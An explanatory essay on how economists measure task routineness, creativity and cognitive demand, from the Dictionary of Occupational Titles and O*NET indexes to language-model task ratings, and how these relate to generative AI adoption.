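# Which Task Characteristics Predict How Much People Use Generative AI

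## Tasks, routine work and generative AI

Generative AI is software, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, that produces text, computer code, images or sound in response to requests in ordinary language. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) draws on a national survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 that has tracked the technology's spread since August 2024. Equitable Growth's short summary of the results, published under the same title (2026), reports that 33% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in August 2024 and 45% did in May 2026. Use varies widely with the kind of work. Among people who prepare research reports, 61% use AI to do so, while nobody who drives trucks to or at work sites reported using it for the driving.

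Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, argued that computers replace people in work that follows explicit rules, such as record-keeping, and assist people in work that calls for problem-solving. In early evidence on generative AI, by contrast, Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025), in *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, found that people used Claude most for tasks that scored high on creativity, complexity and cognitive demand and low on routineness. They measured use by each task's share of a large sample of Claude conversations, and used another language model, Google's Gemini, to score the tasks.

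### Why economists study tasks

A job title covers several kinds of work. O*NET's *Market Research Analysts and Marketing Specialists*, an entry in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists thirteen tasks for that job. Five of them, in shortened form:

- devise surveys and questionnaires, or arrange to get existing data
- gather data on competitors and analyse their prices and sales
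- write reports of findings, with charts
- direct trained survey interviewers
- attend staff conferences and advise management on pricing and promotion

A language model can draft much of a market research analyst's report and suggest questions for the survey, but it is far less useful for running a team of interviewers. A single answer to whether AI can do the analyst's work therefore averages over these activities and may describe none of them well. Agarwal and colleagues make this point using the same occupation.

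Jobs also change while their titles stay the same. Cash machines took over many of a bank teller's functions, although Autor and colleagues noted that the machines could neither verify a signature nor make polite conversation. Before their paper, economists knew that industries and firms that adopted computers employed more college-educated workers, and many described this as technology favouring skill. Autor and colleagues objected that this named the correlation without explaining it, and they looked for an explanation in what computers do, activity by activity. They estimated that almost half of the effect of computerisation on demand for college-educated labour came from changes in tasks within occupations, which data on job titles alone would have missed.

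Tasks also matter for pay. According to Bick and colleagues, work that a technology can do tends to lose value in the labour market, while work that it cannot do but that still has to get done tends to gain value. Predicting how generative AI will affect a job therefore requires knowing which of the job's tasks it does.

### O*NET and its levels

Nearly all the research on this question takes its list of tasks from O*NET. The database's most detailed level consists of *Task Statements*, 18,838 of them in release 31.0, and each belongs to exactly one occupation. A market research analyst's report-writing and a chemist's report-writing are therefore separate entries, even if the two people do much the same work. O*NET also records how relevant and how important each task is to its occupation. A task counts as "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance rating is at least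 3.0.

O*NET groups similar task statements from different occupations into Detailed Work Activities (DWAs), such as "Prepare research reports." Each DWA belongs to one Intermediate Work Activity (IWA), and each IWA belongs to one broader activity. Bick and colleagues used 2,040 DWAs, 332 IWAs, and two broader levels with 37 and 9 categories. The number of DWAs changes slightly between releases, and O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* now has 2,087. O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* contains 24,087 links, so the average DWA covers between eleven and twelve task statements.

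Researchers call entries at any of these levels "tasks", which can mislead. Agarwal and colleagues scored individual task statements. Bick and colleagues asked workers about detailed work activities (DWAs), because their shorter wording is easier to use in a survey. A figure for "writing reports" may therefore cover a single occupation in one study and dozens in another.

### Why computers took the rule-bound work

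The 2003 argument by Autor and colleagues starts from the fact that a computer carries out stored instructions quickly and accurately, provided that the instructions specify what to do in every contingency. They trace this idea back to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from punched cards. On this basis, they call a task *routine* if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Examples include bookkeeping and monitoring the temperature on a steel finishing line.

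Much other work depends on rules that nobody can write down. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "We can know more than we can tell." Such knowledge is usually called tacit, and a task that depends on it is *non-routine*. Autor and colleagues gave two examples, steering a car through city traffic and reading the scrawled handwriting on a cheque. Most adults find both easy, but in 2003 ordinary programs could do neither because programmers could not turn the seeing and steering involved into instructions.

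The rest of the argument is about prices. The real cost of computing had fallen more than a trillion-fold, so firms had a growing reason to hand over any task whose rules somebody could state. Where the rules were missing, the computer could not replace the worker, but it could still help by making the routine inputs to the work cheaper and better. A lawyer with a comprehensive bibliographic search to hand does better research. Autor and colleagues put this into a small model of production:

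Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Q is output, L_R is routine labour, L_N is non-routine labour, C is computer capital, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of non-routine work. Computers and routine labour are added together, so either can replace the other. Routine labour therefore cannot be paid more than the cost of the computing that would replace it. When computing gets cheaper, routine pay falls in proportion, and workers who could do either kind of work move towards the non-routine kind. Computers then supply all the extra routine work that firms want, and also do the routine work that those workers left.

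Sorting work by hand and by head as well gives four cells, with a prediction for each:

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Information work | Record-keeping, calculation, bank-teller service: computers replace workers | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, managing people: computers make workers more productive |
| Manual work | Sorting, repetitive assembly: computers replace workers | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks: little effect either way |

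A task can be dull or repetitive without being "routine" in this sense. Truck driving, for example, is repetitive but counts as non-routine. Market research analysts mostly analyze and write, yet 26% of the respondents in the occupation's O*NET entry called repeating the same tasks "extremely important". Many later rating scales mix the two meanings of "routine", even though a task can score high on one and low on the other.

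### Why a language model escapes the limit

Autor and colleagues wrote that creative and problem-solving tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerisation. In a footnote, they set aside pattern-recognition software, including neural networks, because it was still under development and had been of little importance in the computer revolution up to then.

A language model is a neural network of this kind. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, using an enormous body of text, until the model predicts well what comes next. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on judgements of its own answers. No programmer writes a rule for what makes a paragraph persuasive. The model learns the regularities of persuasive paragraphs from the training text, even those nobody could have stated. Polanyi's obstacle, that people cannot spell out what they know, therefore no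 longer rules a task out, as long as their tacit knowledge leaves examples to learn from. Legal writing leaves many examples, and language models now draft it, although the 2003 table lists it as work in which computers could only help.

The same reasoning may explain why some non-routine work has changed less. Little of what a cleaner knows about getting around a cluttered room is written down.

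The argument explains how creative and analytical work became open to AI, but not why people use AI less on routine work. A model that can draft a legal brief can also fill in a form. Older software may already do the routine work, for example, or workers may not be allowed to paste the records into a chatbot.

### Exposure, use and substitution

The analyst's report also illustrates the difference between exposure, use and substitution, which discussions of AI and jobs often confuse. The task is exposed if a researcher judges that AI could help write the report. Use refers to whether analysts actually turn to AI for it, and substitution refers to whether their employers end up paying for fewer hours of analysts' time. Neither exposure nor use determines whether substitution occurs.

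Exposure scores are predictions made without observing what people do. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) criticise the prevailing scores because they measure whether automation is feasible and leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social conditions that decide whether and how fast it happens. The predicted rate of AI use among medical secretaries and administrative assistants was 61%, according to Equitable Growth, but the survey found 16.8%. Special education teachers (70.9%) and laundry and dry-cleaning workers (49.0%), by contrast, use AI at roughly double the predicted rate, probably because their jobs include planning and communication as well as hands-on work.

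The two sources also measure use differently. The survey measures the *adoption rate*, the percentage of workers doing a task who use AI for it. Conversation records measure the *use share*, the percentage of all AI conversations that concern the task. A task that many people do can have a large use share even if its adoption rate is modest.

Use of generative AI can replace a person's work or support it. An analyst may have it write a whole report or only an outline, and both count as use. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand on online freelance markets fell by 20–50% for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, but they found economic effects of less than 1% in Denmark. The finding by Agarwal and colleagues concerns only use, and heavy use of Claude for creative tasks is compatible both with creative workers losing work and with their getting more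 done.

### Two statistics

Much of the evidence takes the form of a *rank correlation* between a task score and a measure of use. To calculate one, put the tasks in order by score, put them in order again by use, and see how far the two orders agree. The result is 1 if they match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. Here are five of the analyst's tasks with invented numbers:

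| Task | Creativity score (rank) | Use share (rank) | Gap in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design a questionnaire | 8 (1) | 0.30% (2) | 1 |
| Write up findings | 7 (2) | 4.00% (1) | 1 |
| Analyse competitors' prices | 5 (3) | 0.02% (4) | 1 |
| Direct interviewers | 4 (4) | 0.01% (5) | 1 |
| Track industry statistics | 2 (5) | 0.05% (3) | 4 |

The squared gaps add up to 8. The usual formula for Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared gaps) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)), where n is the number of tasks. With five tasks it gives 1 − 48/120, or 0.6, a fairly strong link. Ranks are useful here because a few tasks account for a very large share of AI conversations. In the data of Agarwal and colleagues, the typical task has 0.006% of conversations and the largest has 4.8%, about 800 times as much. An ordinary correlation would depend heavily on these few tasks, but the rank correlation in the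 table would still be 0.6 if write-ups had 40% of conversations instead of 4%.

The *share of variation explained*, or R², measures how much a piece of information improves guesses about a number. Suppose four tasks have adoption rates of 10%, 40%, 30% and 60%. If we guess the average, 35%, for every task, the squared errors add up to 1,300. Now suppose the first two tasks have low exposure scores and the last two have high ones. If we guess each pair's average instead, 25% for the low pair and 45% for the high pair, every guess is off by 15 points and the squared errors add up to 900. Knowing the exposure scores removes 400 of the 1,300, so exposure explains 31% of the variation, even though one low-exposure task has a higher adoption rate (40%) than one high-exposure task (30%). Bick and colleagues estimate that real exposure scores explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption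 across occupations and between 7% and 44% across tasks, depending on the score.

A relationship can be real and sizeable even when its R² is small. Autor and colleagues compared 140 industries by how much of their work was routine in 1960 and how widely they used computers in 1997. Industries with a routine share ten percentage points higher stood, on average, about 19 places higher on a 100-point ranking of computer use. The R² was only 0.10, so routine share accounted for about a tenth of the variation in computer use between industries.

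Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of variation in one set of ranks that the other set explains, so the 0.6 in the invented example corresponds to 36%. The strongest rank correlation that Agarwal and colleagues found between use and any single characteristic was 0.173, for idea generation, or about 3% of the variation.

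## How routine work was measured before generative AI

To test their theory, Autor and colleagues needed to measure how routine each job was. No official statistic did this, so they built a measure from ratings that the US Department of Labor had collected for a different purpose. Researchers have built most later indexes in much the same way, by picking a few ratings that seem to represent routine work from a government database of occupations and combining them. The choice of ratings affects which jobs count as routine and how much routine work seems to have disappeared.

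### Five ratings from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles

The ratings came from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT), the predecessor of O*NET. The Department of Labor first published it in 1939 to help public employment offices place people in jobs. The department's examiners visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 narrowly defined occupations on 44 dimensions, including training time, physical demands and the aptitudes a worker needed. Autor and colleagues chose five of these dimensions after reviewing their definitions, the average scores of occupations in 1970 and the examples in the examiners' handbook. They used one dimension for each type of task, with non-routine information work split into analytic and interactive tasks.

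| Type of task | DOT rating | What the examiners rated | Example from the handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | Mathematics (GED-MATH) | How much mathematics the job requires | Analysing aerodynamic systems (highest level) |
| Non-routine interactive | Direction, control, planning (DCP) | Adaptability to taking responsibility for an activity | Prosecuting a case in court |
| Routine cognitive | Set limits, tolerances or standards (STS) | Adaptability to work that must meet precise standards | Operating a billing machine |
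| Routine manual | Finger dexterity (FINGDEX) | Ability to handle small objects quickly or accurately | Attaching hands to watch faces |
| Non-routine manual | Eye-hand-foot coordination (EYEHAND) | Ability to move hand and foot together in response to what one sees | Driving a bus |

These ratings have no natural unit, so a job rated 4 for finger dexterity does not need twice as much of it as a job rated 2. Autor and colleagues therefore replaced each rating with its percentile rank in the 1960 workforce, before computers had spread. A score of 80 means the job ranked above 80% of 1960 employment on that rating, and the 1960 average is 50 by construction. They then attached the scores from the 1977 edition to census and labour force records showing who worked in which occupation between 1960 and 1998.

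The average moves only when people change occupations. Suppose that ten workers in a hundred leave bookkeeping, with an invented routine score of 90, for management, with a score of 20. The average for all hundred falls by 7 points. The real averages moved like this:

| Type of task | 1970 | 1998 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | 51.9 | 58.7 | +6.8 |
| Non-routine interactive | 50.7 | 62.2 | +11.5 |
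| Routine cognitive | 53.1 | 44.4 | −8.7 |
| Routine manual | 53.5 | 49.2 | −4.3 |
| Non-routine manual | 46.2 | 41.3 | −4.9 |

Both kinds of routine work grew in the 1960s before declining. The decline was much steeper among women, who held most of the country's clerical jobs. Women's average for routine cognitive work fell from 58.2 to 41.6, while men's fell from 50.8 to 46.6.

The timing suggests that computers were responsible. Industries that adopted computers faster also lost routine cognitive work faster. The estimated link was statistically indistinguishable from zero in the 1960s and about four and a half times as strong in the 1990s. Autor and colleagues found that about 92% of the fall in routine cognitive work that they attributed to computers between 1980 and 1998 took place within groups of people with the same level of education, so a better-educated workforce moving into other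 jobs probably explains little of it.

### The routine task intensity index

Five separate scores are awkward if the aim is to rank occupations from most to least routine. Autor and Dorn (2013), in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs and the Polarization of the US Labor Market*, reduced them to one number, the routine task intensity (RTI) index:

RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The routine score is the average of the STS and finger dexterity ratings, the abstract score is the average of the mathematics and DCP ratings, and the manual score is eye-hand-foot coordination. Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing, so the index is the logarithm of routine ÷ (manual × abstract). It is high for jobs with a lot of routine work and little of anything else. Some invented scores on a scale from 0 to 10 show how it behaves:

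| Occupation | Routine | Manual | Abstract | Routine ÷ (manual × abstract) | RTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.39 |
| Manager | 3 | 1 | 8 | 0.375 | −0.98 |
| Machine operator | 8 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Accountant | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.69 |

The clerk scores as far more routine than the manager, as expected. But the machine operator and the accountant get the same score, although the operator does much more routine work and the accountant much more abstract work, because the accountant's low manual score offsets the difference. Very small scores have a large effect on a ratio, so Autor and Dorn raised the lowest 5% of manual and abstract scores to the value at the fifth percentile.

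An occupation counted as routine-intensive if it was in the top third of employment on the index in 1980. Local labour markets with many such jobs later adopted computers faster, and more of their less-educated workers moved into service work such as cleaning, food preparation and personal care. Nationally, the share of working hours in service occupations grew by about 30% between 1980 and 2005.

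### Composites from O*NET

The Department of Labor replaced the DOT with O*NET, which Autor and colleagues considered more up to date but unsuitable for tracking change over time. Researchers who wanted current scores used it anyway. Acemoglu and Autor (2011), in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, built a composite for each type of task from several O*NET ratings:

| Type of task | O*NET ratings in the composite |
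|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | Analysing data or information; thinking creatively; interpreting information for others |
| Non-routine interpersonal | Maintaining personal relationships; guiding and motivating subordinates; coaching others |
| Routine cognitive | Importance of repeating the same tasks; importance of being exact or accurate; structured work, with little freedom to set one's own tasks |
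| Routine manual | Pace set by the speed of equipment; controlling machines; time spent making repetitive motions |
| Non-routine manual | Operating vehicles or equipment; using the hands to handle objects; manual dexterity; spatial orientation |

They rescaled each rating to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, added the ratings together, and rescaled the total in the same way.

This scheme explicitly includes creativity, which none of the five DOT ratings measured. But creativity is only one of three components of the analytic composite, so a job that is mostly data analysis can get the same score as one that is mostly original design. Research using these composites therefore shows how demand for analytic work in general has changed, but cannot separate creativity from the rest of that work.

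### Jobs at the top and bottom

Routine office and factory jobs tend to be in the middle of the pay scale. Managers and professionals earn more, while cleaners and care workers, whose manual work is hard to describe with explicit rules, earn less. If computers replace routine work, employment should shrink in the middle and grow at both ends. Economists call this pattern *job polarisation*.

*The Polarization of Job Opportunities in the U.S. Labor Market* (Autor, 2010) found that four middle-paid groups (sales, office and administrative work, production work, and machine operation and labouring) fell from 57% of US employment in 1979 to 46% in 2009. *Explaining Job Polarization* (Goos, Manning and Salomons, 2014) found that the middle-paid share of employment also fell across 16 Western European countries, by 9.3 percentage points between 1993 and 2010, while the highest-paid share rose by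 5.6 points and the lowest-paid share by 3.7.

According to Deming (2015), US employment in routine occupations fell between 2000 and 2012 at skill levels up to the 80th percentile. Polarisation therefore does not fully describe the period after 2000, since the decline included many jobs well above the middle of the skill scale.

Researchers still disagree about how well routineness explains these shifts, partly because of how it is measured. *Measuring Routine and Cognitive Task Indices Using Large Language Models* (Jeong and Lee, 2024) cites a 2023 comparison by Walo, which counted about six ways of measuring routine task intensity (RTI) and found some better than others at predicting which occupations grow or shrink. One widely used version combines 96 of O*NET's 162 variables, but the theory doesn't specify which variables to include or how to weight them.

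### One score for a whole occupation

All these indexes give everyone in an occupation the same score, and most keep that score fixed for decades. Autor and colleagues could measure how tasks changed within occupations because examiners had revised many DOT entries between 1977 and 1991. Between 1980 and 1998, movement between occupations reduced routine cognitive work by 4.3 points a decade. Changes within occupations reduced it by another 2.8 points, about two-fifths of the total. The 2.8 figure is probably too low, because they assumed that occupations had not changed if the examiners had not revised their entries.

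People with the same job title also do different tasks. In *Putting Tasks to the Test*, Autor and Handel (2015) surveyed workers and found that analytical, routine and manual tasks varied substantially within occupations as well as between them. The tasks workers reported also helped predict their wages. Some official surveys now collect this kind of data. Between 2016 and 2018, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asked two groups of Americans, one interviewed since 1979 and the other since 1997, how much of their time they spent on repetitive tasks and how often they solved complicated problems.

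Broad categories also hide variation. Scotese, an economist who builds finer measures from O*NET, found abstract tasks spread widely across occupations, including those of workers without a college degree. An index that classifies a whole job as "routine" or "manual" misses the job's abstract tasks.

Tasks also take up different amounts of time. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) estimates each task's share of a job from O*NET's survey answers on how often workers do it. The median occupation has 19 tasks, but on average the three largest take up about 31% of the work. O*NET does not record how long a task takes, so this estimate treats every occurrence as equally long. A weekly report that fills an afternoon counts the same as a weekly five-minute call.

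### Ratings that miss the concept

Autor and Price (2013) distinguish tasks from skills in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, their update of the 2003 paper. A task is a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill is a worker's capability for performing tasks. By this distinction, the DOT ratings are an odd source for measuring tasks, because most of them describe what the worker must be able to do. Finger dexterity, for example, is a poor stand-in for routine work, because surgeons and violinists need a great deal of it and neither follows a programmable routine. Mathematics misses some analytic work, since a historian may analyse evidence all day without using any.

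Fernández-Macías and Hurley made a similar complaint in 2017, writing that using finger dexterity as an indicator of routine "seems difficult to justify" (quoted in Jeong and Lee). The later composites do not use it that way either. Acemoglu and Autor count manual dexterity, a closely related measure, towards *non-routine* manual work, so a high dexterity rating moves a job towards routine in the earlier scheme and away from it in theirs.

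Autor and colleagues knew the DOT had flaws, including imprecise definitions and thin coverage of service jobs. As a check, they replaced the single ratings with composites of several DOT variables and repeated the analysis. Within industries in the 1990s, routine cognitive work fell at a rate of 2.4 points a decade on the composite, compared with 3.6 on the original rating. Routine manual work fell by 5.1 points, compared with 3.5. Both kinds of work declined under either set of ratings, but the size of each decline, and which kind fell faster, depended on the ratings used.

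In a newer check, Bouquet and Sheffi had a language model label each O*NET task statement as routine or non-routine and by type, such as cognitive or manual. They combined the labels for 216 occupations, weighting each task by its estimated share of the work, and compared the results with an established set of occupation scores. The two sources shared 58% of their variation for non-routine cognitive work, but only 25% for routine cognitive work, which covers most routine office jobs. Neither source is definitive, but the mismatch makes it risky to rely on a single measure of routine office work. It also affects what researchers conclude about AI, because by Bouquet and Sheffi's labels, the tasks most directly exposed to chatbots make up about 15% of all work and are mostly routine cognitive ones.

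### Rule-bound, repetitive or automatable

Part of the mismatch comes from the word "routine", which means rule-bound in the 2003 theory and repetitive in ordinary speech. Marking forty essays on the same question is repetitive, but nobody can write down the full rules for a good essay. Working out the tax on a single share sale follows published rules at every step, but most people do it once a year at most.

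The older indexes differ in whether they cover repetition or rule-following. The STS rating covers meeting precise standards, which is close to following rules, but not repetition. Haslberger, quoted by Jeong and Lee, argued in 2022 that such measures "completely fail to capture" repetitiveness, which he considered essential to routine work. The O*NET composite does include repetition. According to Singulariki's *Importance of Repeating Same Tasks*, a web page that reproduces O*NET data, one of its three ingredients is how important continuous, repetitive activities, such as key entry or checking entries in a ledger, are to the job. The other two concern accuracy and lack of freedom, and none of the three measures whether the rules for the work could be written down.

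Jeong and Lee's own index gives "routine" another meaning. They had two language models rate O*NET tasks, with the top score for tasks that current technology could do without human oversight and the bottom score for tasks that require human creativity, intuition or unpredictable problem-solving. The same task can therefore become more routine as technology improves. Because the scale also defines creative tasks as non-routine, a negative link between creativity and routineness is partly built in. Jeong and Lee accept that their scores reflect the technology of the moment and advise against using them for the years before 2000.

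### Creativity as a barrier to automation

In 2003, Autor and colleagues used city driving as an example of work that ordinary programs could not do. Ten years later, Google was testing driverless cars on public roads. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) argued that computers were no longer limited to routine work, because machine learning could handle much non-routine work given enough data. They expected three "engineering bottlenecks" to hold automation back: perceiving and handling objects in cluttered surroundings, creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

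They turned this idea into a forecast in three steps:

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they went through 70 occupations and judged whether computer-controlled equipment could do all of each job, assuming that enough data were available.
2. They described each occupation by nine O*NET ratings that stood for the bottlenecks. Creative intelligence had two, originality and knowledge of the fine arts. Social intelligence had four: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others. The other three covered dexterity and cramped workspaces.
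3. They trained a statistical model to predict the hand-made judgements from the nine ratings, and then used it to estimate a probability of automation for 702 occupations.

"The Future of Employment" (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, meaning a probability above 70%, perhaps within "a decade or two". The estimated probability was 99% for telemarketers, 98% for bookkeeping clerks and 61% for market research analysts. It was much lower for graphic designers (8%), software developers (4%), and writers and authors (4%).

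Scoring whole occupations probably inflated the headline estimate of jobs at risk. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) used survey data on what individual workers do, and put only 9% of US jobs at high risk of automation. Many people in "automatable" occupations spent part of their time on work that is hard to automate, such as dealing with other people. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that the AI tools of the 2010s caused similar fears, and that widespread effects on employment had still not appeared by September 2025.

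Frey and Osborne gave writers and designers low risk scores because they expected tasks that call for new ideas to be among the last that computers could take on. Agarwal and colleagues found that people bring such tasks to Claude more than most. This does not directly refute the forecast, which was about whether machines could replace people in whole occupations, not how much people would use them. The fall in demand for freelance writing is harder to reconcile with a 4% risk. Social intelligence may be a stronger barrier to automation. Deming argued in 2015 that skill in dealing with people rests largely on tacit knowledge, and that computers were still very poor substitutes for such work.

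## How a task gets a score for creativity, cognitive demand or routineness

Indexes built from government ratings give everyone in an occupation the same score and include creativity in a broader measure of analytical work. Researchers need more detailed scores to find out which tasks people use generative AI for. Some ask workers what their own jobs involve. Others have a language model rate tasks from their written descriptions, which makes it practical to score thousands of tasks on dozens of scales.

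### Eight questions to European workers

In 2024, interviewers for the European Working Conditions Survey spoke face to face with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, used eight of the survey's questions to give each worker separate scores for abstract and routine work. Henseke converted each answer to yes or no, then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers tend to go together. If workers who report complex tasks also tend to report difficult decisions, the method treats both answers as signs of one underlying trait, or *factor*. A question's *loading* is its correlation with the factor.

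| What the worker reports | Loading on "abstract" | Loading on "routine" |
|---|---|---|
| Complex tasks | 0.751 | 0.050 |
| Difficult decisions | 0.729 | −0.028 |
| Learning new things | 0.726 | −0.007 |
| Unforeseen problems | 0.610 | 0.048 |
| Using foreign languages | 0.495 | 0.001 |
| Repetitive tasks of under 10 minutes | 0.024 | 0.836 |
| Repetitive tasks of under 1 minute | −0.008 | 0.821 |
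| Monotonous tasks | 0.026 | 0.563 |

A squared loading is the share of the variation in a question's answers that the factor accounts for. The abstract factor accounts for 56% of the variation in answers about complex tasks (0.751²) but only about 25% for foreign languages. Its squared loadings, in the first column, add up to 2.24, and dividing by the eight questions shows that it accounts for 28% of the variation overall. The routine factor accounts for 21%, so the two scores together capture about half of the variation in the eight answers. Henseke rescaled both scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a score shows only how a worker compares with the others in the survey.

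None of the eight questions is about creativity. "Abstract" here means solving problems, learning and deciding, so a novelist who answers no to the questions about foreign languages, unforeseen problems and difficult decisions could score below a hotel receptionist who answers yes to all three. The routine questions cover repetition and monotony but not rules, so a tax clerk who applies a different set of rules to every file could get a low routine score. Henseke measures freedom to choose the order, method and speed of one's work in a separate index, whereas Acemoglu and Autor counted a lack of that freedom as part of routine cognitive work.

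In the table, complex tasks have a loading of 0.050 on the routine factor, so workers who report complex tasks are about as likely as anyone else to report repetitive ones. If abstract and routine work were two ends of one scale, this loading would be clearly negative. A nurse, for example, may make difficult decisions and also take blood pressure thirty times a day. Because the scores describe a person's whole job, they cannot show which of the nurse's tasks is the complex one or which of them involved AI.

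### Thirty-five ratings from a language model

Agarwal and colleagues scored each task separately. They chose seven characteristics from labour economics and cognitive science and split each into five parameters:

| Characteristic | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Routine | Frequency of repetition; adherence to procedures; predictability of outcomes; need for supervision; susceptibility to automation |
| Cognitive | Information processing; memory requirements; analytical thinking; problem-solving; learning and adaptation |
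| Social intelligence | Frequency of interaction; complexity of communication; emotional demands; collaboration; social perceptiveness |
| Creativity | Need for innovation; originality of output; flexibility in approach; problem-solving creativity; artistic or aesthetic components |
| Domain knowledge | Specialised knowledge; technical skills; experience; education; updating knowledge |
| Complexity | Number of components; interrelatedness; skill diversity; time pressure; consequence of errors |
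| Decision making | Frequency of decisions; significance of decisions; complexity of choices; information gathering; autonomy |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated each task from 1 to 10 on all 35 parameters, using the task's official O*NET description. The model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, was set to 0. The score for a characteristic is the plain average of its five ratings.

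One O*NET task that they quote is "analyze data to determine feasibility of product proposals." With invented ratings, three of its seven scores would come out like this:

| Routine | | Cognitive | | Creativity | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of repetition | 4 | Information processing | 9 | Need for innovation | 5 |
| Adherence to procedures | 5 | Memory requirements | 6 | Originality of output | 4 |
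| Predictability of outcomes | 4 | Analytical thinking | 9 | Flexibility in approach | 6 |
| Need for supervision | 4 | Problem-solving | 8 | Problem-solving creativity | 6 |
| Susceptibility to automation | 6 | Learning and adaptation | 7 | Artistic components | 1 |
| **Average** | **4.6** | | **7.8** | | **4.4** |

A cognitive score of 7.8 out of 10 is below the median of 8.2 for the tasks in the study, because Gemini rated most of them as demanding. Half of all cognitive scores fall between 7.4 and 8.8, so small differences in rating can change a task's rank a lot. If Gemini had rated memory and problem-solving one point higher each, the task would have moved up to the median. Creativity scores are more spread out, with the middle half running from 3.0 to 6.8, so a one-point difference in a rating changes a task's rank less. Rank matters because Agarwal and colleagues relate the scores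 to AI use through rank correlations.

### Problems with the ingredients

One of the five parameters in the Routine score is "susceptibility to automation", defined as the likelihood that the task can be automated. If Gemini had rated the feasibility task 9 on this parameter instead of 6, the task's Routine score would have risen from 4.6 to 5.2, without the task being any more repetitive or rule-bound. Agarwal and colleagues want to explain why people use a new automation technology for some tasks and not others, but a fifth of the Routine score is itself a judgement about whether machines can do the task.

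The automatability ratings could bias the results in either direction. If Gemini gave high ratings to tasks that chatbots do well, heavily used tasks would look more routine, which would hide part of a negative link between routineness and use. If it gave high ratings to tasks that ordinary software took over long ago, the ratings would exaggerate the link. The negative link does not depend on these ratings, though, because repetition and predictability each correlate negatively with use on their own. The problem is worse for Jeong and Lee's index, which defines routineness entirely by automatability.

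"Need for supervision" is also a doubtful sign of routine work. A trainee surgeon's operations need close supervision and are not routine, while an experienced payroll clerk may do routine work with almost none. In the plain average, a high supervision rating makes the trainee's operations look more routine.

Of the 35 parameters, "idea generation" has the strongest correlation with Claude use, but it is missing from the published list, which has five other parameters under Creativity. It could be a renamed version of "flexibility in approach" or "problem-solving creativity", or the list may have changed between the scoring and the writing. Either way, a reader cannot tell what Gemini was rating. This matters because Agarwal and colleagues compare the correlations for idea generation and innovation to conclude that people use AI more for brainstorming than for applied innovation.

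The equal weights also cause problems. Artistic value makes up a fifth of the Creativity score, so a chemist's task of designing a new kind of experiment could get 10 on the other four parameters and 1 on artistic value, for an average of 8.2, while a stage designer's task can reach 10. Time pressure and the consequences of errors count towards Complexity in the same way, although a simple task, such as switching off the right circuit breaker, can be urgent and dangerous.

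Several parameters also overlap. Cognitive includes problem-solving, and Creativity includes problem-solving creativity. "Flexibility in approach" is close to the opposite of "adherence to procedures". As this overlap would suggest, the scores move together. Cognitive, Complexity and Decision Making all correlate with one another above 0.75, and each correlates with Routine at −0.61 or stronger. Two components account for 82.3% of the variation in the seven characteristics. Agarwal and colleagues' description of heavily used tasks as creative, complex, cognitively demanding and non-routine is therefore closer to two findings than four.

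Some of this overlap probably reflects the work itself, since a task with many interacting parts usually takes more thought. Some may come from the rating process. People who rate others on many qualities at once tend to let one general impression influence every answer (the halo effect), and a language model may do something similar with a task description that sounds impressive. This would be more likely if Gemini gave all 35 ratings in one reply, but Agarwal and colleagues do not say whether it did. The European workers' answers show no such opposition between complex and repetitive work, though they describe whole jobs, which can include both kinds of task.

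The study reports no comparison with human raters. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the scores are a stand-in for human judgement and may be biased. A partial check would be fairly easy, because O*NET already has ratings of how important "thinking creatively" is in each occupation. Researchers could average Gemini's Creativity scores over the tasks in each occupation and see whether the averages rank occupations in roughly the same order as O*NET's ratings.

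### Sorting tasks into classes

Autor and Thompson (2025) used a language model more simply in their research on how automation changes the expertise that jobs require. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 assign each task description to exactly one of five classes, the same five types of work that Acemoglu and Autor's composites cover. The prompt defined each class and gave a few examples, such as data entry for routine cognitive work and medical diagnosis for non-routine analytic work.

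In their data, a classified-advertising clerk's task of adding up the lines in new and expired advertisements counts as routine cognitive, while a photographer's task of editing digital images to get a particular effect counts as non-routine cognitive. The feasibility task above would almost certainly count as analytic too.

This protocol stays closer to the 2003 theory than the 35-parameter scale does, because its main test is whether somebody could write down the rules, although its definition of routine cognitive work also includes repetition. It loses information by grouping creative tasks with other analytic ones, as the older composites do, and by counting each task as either routine or not, even when half of it follows a script.

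Autor and Thompson checked 100 of the labels by hand and agreed with 89. Given the sample size, the true rate of agreement is plausibly between about 83% and 95%. Reviewing an existing label is also an easier test than assigning one independently, because reviewers may accept a doubtful label that they would not have chosen.

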